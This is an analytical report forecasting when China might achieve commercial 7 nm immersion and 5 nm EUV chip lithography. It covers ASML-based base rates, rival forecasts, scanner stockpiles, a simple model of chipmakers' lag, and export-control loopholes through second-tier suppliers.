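| 7 nm immersion | Industry, earlier bound | 1988 to 2018: 30 years | 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion | Industry, later bound | 1991 to 2018: 27 years | 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion | Product, earlier bound | 2007 to 2015: 8 years | 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm immersion | Product, later bound | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |
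| 5 nm EUV | Industry, earlier bound | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, later bound | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product, earlier bound | 2008 to 2020: 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product, later bound | 2006 to 2020: 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each pair as its median. The two methods give 2035 and about 2034 for immersion, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. AI Futures Project presents these dates as base rates, meaning simple estimates from past experience that a forecaster should adjust. It doesn't publish an adjusted forecast or any probabilities, but it thinks anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

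### What one company's history can support

The width of the 2033 to 2036 range comes from choosing between two end dates in the history of one company. The range does not account for how much faster or slower a different company might be, so it is not a confidence interval.

Other reasonable starting dates change the forecasts a lot. China renewed its lithography programme in 2008 after the first attempt failed, and adding the same 30 years to 2008 gives 2038 instead of 2032. The 2032 date is also generous to China because it treats SMEE in 2002 as comparable to Nikon in 1988, although Nikon already had a finished research machine and SMEE had nothing. AI Futures Project concedes a similar point about ASML, which began as a spin-out of an existing effort at Philips. A fairer starting date for the rest of the world would be earlier than 1988, which would make China's date later.

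The product-level dates depend on which old ASML machine the Chinese scanner resembles. If the machine tested in 2025 matched the NXT:1950i of 2009, as the Financial Times comparison implies, commercial 7 nm use would come between 2031 and 2034. If Chinese firms in 2026 were only where ASML was in 2004, as the bank UBS believes, it would come between 2037 and 2040 by the same calculation.

The earlier bound, 2033, is also inconsistent with the milestone of large-scale commercial use, because it is based on the years until ASML first shipped a suitable scanner. For large-scale commercial use, the product-level method gives only 2036. China might not need those last three years for immersion, because SMIC already has a 7 nm process and would have to adapt it to a different scanner, whereas TSMC had to develop one. The same argument doesn't apply to EUV, because SMIC has no EUV process to adapt.

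The choice of ASML as the model matters more than any of these dates, because ASML's history shows how long a successful effort takes but not how likely an effort is to succeed. AI Futures Project leaves out Nikon because ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion scanners in 2024. But Nikon's small share is itself evidence of how hard it is to make a scanner a commercial success. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author reports 30 years in chip lithography, argues that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced factories. Canon and Nikon also both struggled to make EUV machines that paid for themselves.

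Speed is the other thing that a single case cannot settle. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that China develops scanners 1.5 times as fast as ASML and its partners did, so that every interval shrinks by a third:

| Milestone and method | Base rate | At 1.5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion, industry | 2032–2038 | 2022–2029 |
| 7 nm immersion, product | 2033–2036 | 2030–2032 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | 2038–2044 | 2030–2036 |
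| 5 nm EUV, product | 2037–2039 | 2033–2034 |

One of these dates, 2022, has already passed. If 2002, the year SMEE was founded, is the right starting point, China has so far been slower than this pace, and a speed-up could apply only to future years. The product-level rows are therefore more useful, because they count from 2025. In those rows, the speed-up brings immersion forward by three or four years and EUV by four or five.

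To have 7 nm immersion in commercial use by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML and TSMC eleven, or work 2.2 times as fast. For EUV by 2030, it would have to work 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. It is just as possible that China will be slower than ASML was. At two-thirds of ASML's speed, immersion would arrive between 2037 and 2041, and EUV between 2043 and 2046.

### Reasons for earlier and later dates

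The best reason to expect China to move faster is that ASML has already found a way that works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin, and a Chinese team can start with tin. The basic approach to EUV is public, with decades of academic research behind it. AI Futures Project adds that Chinese firms can learn by stealing trade secrets, hiring ASML's former employees, buying foreign parts and taking apart the scanners they own.

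China's toolmakers also have more money and a surer market than ASML's suppliers had. Those suppliers needed a business case before investing in EUV, and for years they could not tell whether it would be profitable. In China, the third phase of the Big Fund, the state's main chip investment fund, aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. Demand for AI chips could support orders for more than 100 machines a year, compared with tens a year in the early years of ASML's EUV sales.

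A less likely route is to replace ASML's light source. A project associated with Tsinghua University to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. AI Futures Project is sceptical, because turning a light source into a commercial scanner would take much more work.

AI gives Chinese toolmakers an advantage that ASML did not have in the 2010s. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write such software. They could also help with measurement and with computational lithography, which corrects the pattern on a photomask for distortions in printing. AI Futures Project expects later systems to replace some physical experiments with simulation, run automated laboratories and get more information from each remaining experiment. But toolmakers still have to build mirrors and lasers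 and expose real wafers.

How much AI helps depends on how much of the development time goes into software, design and analysis. If that share is half and AI doubles its speed, development would take three quarters as long, and the product-level estimate for immersion would move from 2033–2036 to 2031–2033. Even if AI made that half instantaneous, the physical work would still take four to five and a half years. AI Futures Project calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty and does not estimate it.

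Most of the reasons for expecting later dates have to do with testing. ASML developed EUV so closely with TSMC that TSMC's director for EUV described the two companies as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going through more than a decade without commercial production. Chinese chipmakers have been much less willing partners. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine. A factory that can use an ASML scanner gets better yields and more wafers from it than from a domestic one.

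The government can push factories to use domestic machines, and export controls give factories their own reason to do so. But willing factories may still be worse at testing the machines. If SMIC's yields at 7 nm are already low, its engineers have fewer good wafers to test with and may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another machine caused a defect. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment also limit the advanced production lines available for testing an EUV scanner.

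China's supply chain is also weaker than ASML's, and a single weak part can hold up an entire machine. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both of which led the world before EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype 193 nm laser meant for 90 and 65 nm scanners, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion machine needs. Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresists used in DUV lithography, and they have barely started on those for EUV.

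Copying, hiring and AI should mostly shorten the time needed to build a working scanner. They do less to shorten the years of factory testing. China may therefore produce prototypes faster than ASML did but still take about as long as ASML, or longer, to reach commercial-scale use.

### What rival forecasts count as success

UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years (2028 to 2031) and thinks EUV is unlikely within ten. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank relied on patents, especially for light sources and lasers, when it placed China's EUV technology at ASML's level of about 2004. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, UBS's idea of success in immersion includes chipmakers starting to make chips with the machines.

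However, UBS does not specify a node, so a large number of 28 nm scanners would satisfy its forecast without meeting the 7 nm milestone. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the NXT:1950i in 2009. If China took the same five years from 2026, it would have its own equivalent of the NXT:1950i in 2031, at the end of UBS's range. UBS's date for immersion is therefore compatible with ASML's pace, although it is earlier than every date in the AI Futures forecast.

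Patents are weak support for such a forecast because they show that engineers are working on a problem, and many never lead to a product. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備* (2026) reports that UBS's own analysts expect Chinese scanners to lag ASML's in yield and output, and doubt that anyone outside China will use them. The article also words the EUV forecast more narrowly than TrendForce does. It says China is unlikely to develop a true replacement for ASML's best EUV technology within a decade, which does not rule out a worse machine that can still make chips.

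Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenised DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. A DUV scanner with a Japanese component would not count as fully indigenised. The bar for EUV is very low. AI Futures Project points out that ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, and by that standard China's 2025 prototype may already qualify.

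Beijing officially aims for its EUV project to produce usable chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic (cited in Köhler, 2026, *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?*). Industry experts expect competitive series production to take considerably longer.

These dates fit well with a forecast of 2037 to 2039. ASML took two to four years to get from demonstration machines to the full prototype of 2010, then ten more to TSMC's 5 nm production. At the same pace, counting from 2025, China would have its full prototype between 2027 and 2029. If such a prototype makes the first usable chips in 2028 or 2030, comparable production would follow ten years later, in 2038 or 2040.

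Zeiss estimates that China will need 15 years, or until about 2041, to catch up with ASML in EUV lithography. Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's semiconductor division, called 15 years reasonable, but he also says in Kwon (2026), *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*, that China's actual progress is hard to gauge.

| Source of the date | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates from ASML | 7 nm-capable immersion scanners in large-scale use | 2032–2038 |
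| UBS | High-volume production of immersion scanners, any node | 2028–2031 |
| Patel | DUV scanners without foreign parts | by 2030 |
| Base rates from ASML | 5 nm-capable EUV scanners in large-scale use | 2037–2044 |
| Rohmund | China develops its own EUV scanners | about 2041 |
| UBS | A Chinese replacement for ASML's EUV | after 2036 |
| Patel | "Pre-commercial" EUV scanners | by 2030 |
| Beijing's target | Usable chips made with EUV | 2028 |
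| People in the EUV project | Usable chips made with EUV | 2030 |

A group of Chinese academics and industry executives, some of them from Naura and the memory maker YMTC, has proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They want a self-sufficient 28 nm production chain, stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. AI Futures Project estimates that a trial line in 2030 would lead to large-scale use in the early 2030s, which is the early end of its own range. The group's goals are therefore roughly in line with base rates, even though its members would benefit from an ambitious plan.

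### Expert panels and crowds

In an early attempt at a forecast, CSET asked seven semiconductor experts in 2021 when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. AI Futures Project considers that wording vague. It is unclear, for example, whether the industry would count as competitive if it made every scanner China's factories need but sold none abroad. The experts' view of what held China back has held up better. They rated people with technical know-how as the most important input, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines for study combined.

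RAND, an American research organisation, later wrote much more precise questions. Its RAND Forecasting Initiative put two of them to an online crowd from 22 October to 30 November 2024, to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered production, before 1 January 2026, of immersion scanners that process at least 140 wafers an hour. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) covered production, before 1 January 2030, of EUV scanners that process at least 90 wafers an hour. Each threshold was about half the speed of ASML's latest model of that type, and machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstration did not count.

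A speed threshold excludes machines that are precise but slow. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes one such Chinese machine, Xizhi, which draws circuits directly onto the wafer with an electron beam. But the RAND questions had no overlay or node requirement, so a fast scanner that could print only 28 nm chips would have counted.

The crowd gave immersion a 37 percent chance and high-volume EUV by 2030 a 45 percent chance. The answer on immersion was almost certainly no, as SMIC had only begun testing a Chinese scanner in 2025. The EUV forecast is harder to defend, because 2030 is seven years before the earliest date that base rates suggest, and China had not yet sold an immersion scanner at the time. RAND did not score the answers, so the crowd had little reason to be careful.

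In May 2026 RAND published its comparison of the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise them. The panel was slightly more accurate, and both groups named similar factors, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). This is very weak evidence for preferring experts, because only the immersion question had been resolved by then. Its answer was no, so the group that gave the lower probability scored better, whether because of better judgement or a general tendency to doubt.

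The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine. AI Futures Project warns that a single prototype could meet that description many years before commercial use.

### What the deliveries of 2026 change

In July 2026, a month after the AI Futures forecast came out, ASML's share price fell more than 7 percent in a day on news that Aishengna was producing immersion scanners. *Mid-2030s at the earliest* presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

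AI Futures Project had allowed for the reported progress in its forecast. It knew that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner and that the scanner's maker was aiming for mass production in 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, with years of work remaining before high-volume 7 nm production. In 2026, a handful of 28 nm machines arrived for testing. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial deployment.

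The deliveries could still justify a somewhat earlier date. If the 2026 scanners match the NXT:1950i, China is a year ahead of the product-level schedule, and commercial 7 nm use moves to between 2032 and 2035. But production has already run into trouble, with TrendForce reporting delays among local suppliers in 2026.

The news weakens the industry-level method more, because that method treats SMEE as a stand-in for all of China. SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng about three years after Yuliangsheng was founded. This speed suggests that SMEE's early failures are a poor guide to China's future progress.

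AI Futures Project advises watching how far chipmakers adopt the scanners and paying little attention to announcements. Purchases alone are weak evidence, since the government can require them. Stronger evidence would be SMIC using the scanners for the finest layers of chips it sells, then ordering more because they worked. Overlay figures from a production line would show whether multipatterning at 7 nm is realistic.

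The next model, a Chinese counterpart to the NXT:1980Di, matters even more. It would ship in 2033 on ASML's timetable, or in 2030 at 1.5 times ASML's speed. If one is making 7 nm chips in volume before 2030, the dates derived from base rates are too late. If Chinese scanners are still limited to coarse layers in 2030, even 2036 will seem too early.

A working chip made with a Chinese EUV machine in 2028 would be impressive but consistent with the base rates, because at ASML's pace China would have a full prototype at about that time. Commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV scanners in the early 2030s would contradict the base rates.

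## How buying foreign machines shortens the chipmakers' lag

*Export Controls* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Chinese chipmakers were two years or less behind American ones, compared with 7 to 10 years in 1986. Chinese machines were still not good enough for a modern factory, and GAO attributed the progress largely to manufacturing technology that China had acquired abroad.

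### From ten years to two

GAO compared the smallest features that the best commercial factories in each country could make. It collected the Chinese figures from the factories themselves in 2001, and used Intel and an industry roadmap, among other sources, for the American ones. By GAO's definition, each new generation shrinks the features by about 28 percent. This rule converts GAO's five data points into generations:

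| Data point | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3.00 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2002 (estimate) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

China fell further behind at first, then made up more than five generations. GAO later dated the rapid catch-up to 1994 through 2002. Foreign companies began investing heavily in Chinese chip factories in about 1995, which fits GAO's explanation.

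However, China imported capital and know-how along with the machines. Five of its eight newest factories were joint ventures with companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign capital paid for the other three. The foreign partners brought production methods and trained Chinese staff, so GAO's data cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of the know-how.

The result also depends on one factory, SMIC, which had started only in 2000 and was not yet running at full capacity. It was the only one of the eight that could make 0.18-micron features. Without it, the best Chinese factories would have been at 0.25 microns, two generations behind. The US Defense Department doubted that China had come so far and cited a RAND study, but GAO replied that the study relied on data from 1997.

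China could buy the machines because the United States was the only exporting country that objected. During the Cold War, Western allies could sell listed goods to China only if all of them agreed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced that system in 1996 and had 33 members by 2002, let each government decide for itself, even if another member had refused the same sale. In 1998 the United States stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese research institute, and the German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent one. Members also shared no export data on 97 percent of the electronics items on their lists. GAO concluded that the arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment.

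The United States also did little to restrict these sales. Between 1997 and 2000 it reviewed licence applications for nearly $1.6 billion of equipment and materials for China and denied less than 1 percent of them by value. Officials told GAO that the unwritten aim was to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind, though the Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that this was their policy. The exports they licensed helped China narrow the gap to less than two generations.

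The gap was still one generation six years later, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). SMIC was making 65 nm chips while American companies were making 45 nm chips, which put SMIC one to two years behind. Foreign toolmakers received about 97 percent of what factories in China spent on equipment in 2006. Chinese toolmakers received $56 million, and China had no domestic source of lithography machines. SMIC also bought know-how, licensing IBM's 45 nm process in December 2007.

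Most Chinese factories were far behind SMIC. In 2006, 82 percent of the country's capacity was four to seven generations old, and imported machines had brought only about 7 percent within one generation of the best.

### A simple model of the lag

How much imports help depends on which machines are for sale. The following model is only an illustration, and it applies to one node at a time:

chipmakers' lag = the largest value, across all types of machine, of min(D, F), plus T

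D is the domestic lag, the years between the first machine good enough for the node and a comparable Chinese one. F is the number of years before China can buy a foreign machine that is good enough. The chipmaker takes whichever comes first, so its wait for each type of machine is the smaller of D and F. It needs every type before it can start, so the longest of these waits determines when it starts. T is how much longer it takes to learn to run the line than the leading chipmaker took.

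ASML shipped the first scanner suitable for 7 nm, the NXT:1980Di, in 2015. If China matched ASML's pace, it would ship an equivalent in 2033, so D for lithography is 18 years. China could buy ASML's scanners, so F was roughly zero. The other numbers below are invented: a domestic lag of 5 years in etching and 12 years in atomic layer deposition, and 4 years of learning.

| What China can buy | Wait for scanners | Wait for etching machines | Wait for atomic layer deposition | Chipmakers' lag |
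|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 years |
| Everything except etching machines | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 years |
| Everything except scanners | 18 | 0 | 0 | 22 years |
| Nothing | 18 | 5 | 12 | 22 years |
| Only scanners that arrive 6 years late, and all other machines | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 years |

In this model, a complete ban delays 7 nm chips no longer than a ban on scanners alone. Better Chinese etching machines would not help a chipmaker that was waiting for scanners. In the last row, the lag falls by more than half. That row could describe a less advanced foreign supplier replacing a barred one.

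The model's biggest omission is multipatterning, because the model treats a machine as either good enough for a node or not. At 5 nm, for example, TSMC used EUV scanners, and ASML began shipping its high-volume model in 2017. If China moves from its 2025 prototype at ASML's pace, it would ship an equivalent between 2034 and 2036, 17 to 19 years after ASML. Adding that lag and 4 years of learning to TSMC's 2020 start puts Chinese 5 nm chips in the early 2040s. But SMIC already sells chips that fall between TSMC's 7 and 5 nm processes, made with immersion scanners. Multipatterning lets a chipmaker make up for an older machine by spending more, so the lag in years partly depends on how much the chipmaker is willing to spend.

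The model also leaves out how many machines a chipmaker can buy. A few imported scanners are enough to reach a node, but not to supply a country with chips. And it treats learning as separate from buying, although toolmakers teach their customers. Before the US rules of October 2022, foreign suppliers could help Chinese factories plan advanced production lines, install and repair the machines, and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that some suppliers even developed advanced production processes under contract for Chinese clients. A chipmaker that can no longer buy from these suppliers may therefore wait longer for its machines and take longer to learn.

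### SMIC at 7 nm

SMIC's 7 nm process resembles the case in the first row of the table. SMIC could import the kind of immersion scanner that TSMC had used in 2018 because, as AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* points out, the ban on EUV exports did not cover it. SMIC therefore had almost no wait for scanners, and learning probably accounts for most of its lag at this node.

SMIC's lag was about four years, counting to its first 7 nm chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), puts the lag at five years because it counts to 2023, when SMIC's N+2 process shipped. That process made the Kirin 9000S, the chip in a well-known Huawei phone. SMIC also had help with learning. Liang Mong Song, who came to lead the company after working at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him, and AI Futures Project credits them with making SMIC a global player.

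In 2008 SMIC was only one to two years behind. It had access to foreign lithography in both periods, so access alone does not explain why its lag grew. One possible reason is that 7 nm requires much more multipatterning than 65 nm did, and a process with more steps takes longer to master.

AI Futures Project writes that China cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV. Line pitch is not the reason. Immersion scanners have a practical limit of 80 nm pitch, but self-aligned quadruple patterning divides that by four, to 20 nm, and TSMC's 5 nm process needs only 28 nm.

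Cutting the lines is harder. As a rough calculation, suppose that two cuts less than 80 nm apart always need separate masks. If neighbouring lines are 40 nm apart, as in TSMC's 7 nm process, the factory needs at least two masks for the cuts. If the lines are 28 nm apart, it needs at least three, and it has to place every cut more accurately because the target is 30 percent narrower.

Patel and colleagues report rumours that SMIC's yields are poor, especially for large AI chips. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect because they cover more area. If defects occur at random and 80 percent of chips survive at a size of one square centimetre, only about 26 percent survive at six square centimetres. A process that is tolerable for phone chips may therefore be very wasteful for AI chips.

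Patel and colleagues think that SMIC's advanced factories would lose money without subsidies, but that these subsidies are tiny compared with what China has spent on electric vehicles, steel and solar power. The government could therefore pay for chips somewhat more advanced than 7 nm, even though no commercial company would make them the way SMIC would. The lag would still grow, because TSMC already makes 2 nm chips.

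### How much China has bought

China's spending on chipmaking equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. That total covers far more than advanced production. It includes machines for old nodes, machines for foreign-owned factories in China, and machines made by Chinese companies.

Scanner imports are a better guide to how far China can take the 7 nm route. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It does not say whether this includes dry machines, but the number is probably too low to include them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that China bought most of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 and most of its dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024. If ASML sold about as many immersion scanners in 2024 as in 2025, when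 it shipped about 130, China bought more than 65 in 2024 alone.

In October 2026, Shilov (2026) reported a larger count in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, with 343 immersion machines in China, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7 nm chips. This count covers the total stock, so it should be higher than four years of imports. If China's share of ASML's immersion scanners since 2024 matched its share of ASML's sales, it has received another 60 to 70. The remaining 100 or so would then have to come from before 2021 or from Nikon, which is plausible.

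Other published totals are less useful. ASML's head in China once gave a total of about 1,400 machines, but that included measuring equipment. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* now carries a correction stating that the number in its headline came from a mistranslation.

If the count of 270 is right, China has many more suitable scanners than its 7 nm production requires. ASML's fastest immersion scanners could process about 2.7 million wafers a year. If a Chinese factory achieves half of that, and each 7 nm wafer goes through the scanner 34 times, the number of lithography steps ASML counted for immersion alone, one scanner could handle about 3,300 wafers a month. A factory making 50,000 a month would then need about 15.

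Most of the 270 scanners are therefore probably printing memory chips and older kinds of logic chips. China could move some of them to 7 nm production, which is a reason to doubt AI Futures Project's claim that the country can expand that production only with more imports or better domestic scanners. But the scanners' owners would lose the output they now get from them, and SMIC would still need enough of every other machine and acceptable yields.

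Huawei has been another large buyer. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of factories tied to the company would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Together with SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which both work closely with Huawei, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half the equipment came from American companies. The network is secretive, so the estimate is hard to check.

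It is also hard to tell from a purchase which chips a machine will make. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings that count as separate factories under US rules. One could import machines that the other could not, but an automated overhead track can carry wafers between the buildings. The track would make it easy for SMIC to use the machines in the less restricted building for 7 nm chips, though it doesn't prove that SMIC does so.

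China became an important market for foreign toolmakers. It provided 26.3 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, according to annual report figures quoted by TechPowerUp, and 33 percent in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* puts the share at about 20 percent in 2026. Some of that drop may reflect growing sales elsewhere. CSIS found that Tokyo Electron's sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world up to 2024. The same was true of the three largest American toolmakers in every year from 2016.

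State-owned companies did much of the buying. The House committee found that in 2024 they provided most of the revenue that the toolmakers it investigated earned in China. Their share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled in two years.

### Machines bought in advance

Much of this buying was probably early. CSIS thinks Chinese chipmakers brought purchases forward because they expected tighter export controls. SMIC did so openly in late 2023, when it asked its suppliers to speed up deliveries because of geopolitics and raised its investment budget for the year to $7.5 billion, SemiWiki reported.

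The evidence that machines sat unused is weaker. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. A month later an executive at Lam Research spoke of customers stocking up. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed. The toolmakers' statements are credible because they know what they delivered and often install it, but they didn't say how many machines were idle. SMIC said it wanted faster deliveries for factories it was already building.

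The slowdown also came later than the executives' remarks suggested. China still accounted for a third of ASML's sales in 2025, and its share fell sharply only in 2026. Either the chipmakers were using the machines faster than their suppliers thought, or they kept adding to their stocks.

A stockpile postpones the effect of a ban. In the model, a chipmaker's wait stays at zero after exports stop until it has installed its last spare scanner. But a stockpile of immersion scanners does not help with nodes that need EUV. Stockpiling may also hold back Chinese toolmakers, because a factory with foreign machines in storage has less need for domestic ones. CSIS suggests this as one possible reason why Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew more slowly after 2021.

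In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that two Chinese memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, had bought enough DUV scanners from ASML to cover three years of expansion, according to a Taiwanese summary, 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). Because both companies make memory chips, the three-year figure doesn't apply to SMIC or to China's supply of AI processors.

The three-year estimate also depends on the companies' expansion plans. A company that grows twice as fast as planned will use up its scanners in half the time, and both CXMT and YMTC have reasons to expand quickly. Chen (2026) reports in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* that CXMT's revenue had grown more than sevenfold by the third quarter of 2026, and that its share of world revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, had reached 9 percent. YMTC ranked third in shipments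 of NAND, the memory used for storage.

If the plans hold and CXMT and YMTC can keep the scanners running, the scanners will last until about the autumn of 2029. A Chinese counterpart to the NXT:1980Di would arrive later than that, even if Chinese developers worked one and a half times as fast as ASML did. Less capable Chinese scanners, such as Aishengna's, could take over the coarser layers of memory chips sooner. For the finest layers, CXMT and YMTC would probably have to import more scanners or slow their expansion.

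## When the leading supplier is barred: buying from second-tier suppliers

An export ban by one country blocks only that country's machines. If the United States stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory can buy the nearest equivalent from Tokyo Electron. It has to use a Chinese machine only if no available foreign one is better. The ban therefore sets the factory back by the gap between the leading machine and the next best foreign one, which may be much smaller than the gap between the leading machine and the best Chinese one.

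In the lag model, F (the wait for a foreign machine) is now the number of years the second-tier supplier trails the leader. The table below keeps two of the invented figures from earlier, a five-year domestic lag in etching and four years of learning. It also assumes that every other machine is for sale.

| Who may sell etching machines to China | Wait for etching machines | Chipmakers' lag |
|---|---|---|
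| Everyone | 0 | 4 years |
| Everyone but the leader, and the runner-up is just as good | 0 | 4 years |
| Everyone but the leader, and the runner-up's machines are three years older | 3 | 7 years |
| No foreign company | 5 | 9 years |

If the runner-up's tools are as good as the leader's, the leader loses its sales but the ban does not delay China. If the runner-up's tools are three years behind, the ban delays China by three years, compared with five under a complete embargo. If Chinese toolmakers were only two years behind the leader, the chipmaker would buy from them after two years, and the runner-up would not affect the delay.

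A runner-up's machine can also be just as advanced but slower. If it processes 20 percent fewer wafers an hour, the chipmaker needs 25 percent more machines, which raises its costs but doesn't set its technology back. The gap between the two suppliers can narrow over time, because Chinese orders fund the runner-up's research while the leader loses that income.

### The next best seller for each machine

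In several types of machine the leader isn't American to begin with. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a study for CSIS, name these companies among the main sellers:

| Type of machine | American sellers | Sellers in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi, Screen (Japan); SEMES (South Korea) |
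| Atomic layer deposition | Lam Research | ASM International (Netherlands); Kokusai, Tokyo Electron, Optorun (Japan) |
| Epitaxy (growing a crystal layer on the wafer) | Veeco | Aixtron (Germany); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Onto Innovation | Lasertec, Rigaku, Screen (Japan); Zeiss (Germany) |
| Testing | Teradyne, Cohu | Advantest, Accretech (Japan); UniTest, DI Corporation (South Korea) |

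ASM International has more than half the market for atomic layer deposition, so an American ban removes one of its rivals but leaves the leader available. The leader also remains available in resist coating, where Tokyo Electron has almost the whole market. In dry etching, Japanese firms sell about half as much as American ones, which makes Tokyo Electron a serious runner-up. Market share doesn't measure how many years behind it is, though. China has less choice in chemical vapour deposition, because firms outside the United States and China have only 15 percent of that market.

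Some types of inspection machine have only two major sellers. For example, one American and one Israeli company dominate the market for machines that inspect wafer-level packaging, so barring the American company from selling to China could shift its Chinese sales to the Israeli one. Reinsch and colleagues still count advanced measuring machines, along with lithography, among the types of equipment where export controls can most easily create a choke point.

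Lithography is different because the leader is Dutch and the second-tier suppliers are both Japanese. Canon can replace ASML only for coarser layers. Only ASML and Nikon build scanners that use 193 nm light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*, so Canon's scanners use longer wavelengths. SemiAnalysis calculated that the best 248 nm scanners could print the 64 nm wire pitch of TSMC's 16 nm node with quadruple patterning, at a comfortable k₁ of 0.48. But China already has immersion scanners that do this in fewer steps, so Canon's machines are more useful for old nodes and for the undemanding layers of new ones.

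Tokyo Electron is the most important alternative to American suppliers because it competes with them in etching, deposition and cleaning. In 2024 it sold $1.23 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Those sales made up 21.3 percent of its revenue in China, which implies a total of about $5.8 billion. Few such figures exist for the smaller suppliers. Reinsch and colleagues say that public data is too limited to estimate how much Chinese business has moved to third countries.

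### Where the other countries' rules are looser

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each require licences for a list of advanced machines, whoever the Chinese buyer is. Their rules differ more for machines outside those lists. Many machines are "node-agnostic", meaning the same model can help make old chips or advanced ones. An American toolmaker needs a licence to send such a machine to a company on the Entity List or to a factory that makes advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands have no close equivalent of the Entity List, although both have put some limits on particular buyers.

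Servicing is the other big difference. American citizens need a licence even to repair a machine in an advanced Chinese factory. By contrast, Reinsch and colleagues found that Japanese and Dutch companies could keep engineers on site. Toolmakers usually station teams in their customers' factories, so a buyer who chooses Tokyo Electron over Lam Research also gets more dependable help running the machine.

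| | United States | Japan and the Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced machines, any Chinese buyer | Licence | Licence under national rules | US rule since December 2024 |
| Other machines, buyers on the Entity List | Licence | Mostly unrestricted | US rule for a broad range of machines |
| Engineers in advanced factories | Licence | Mostly unrestricted | No national rule like the American one in 2024 |

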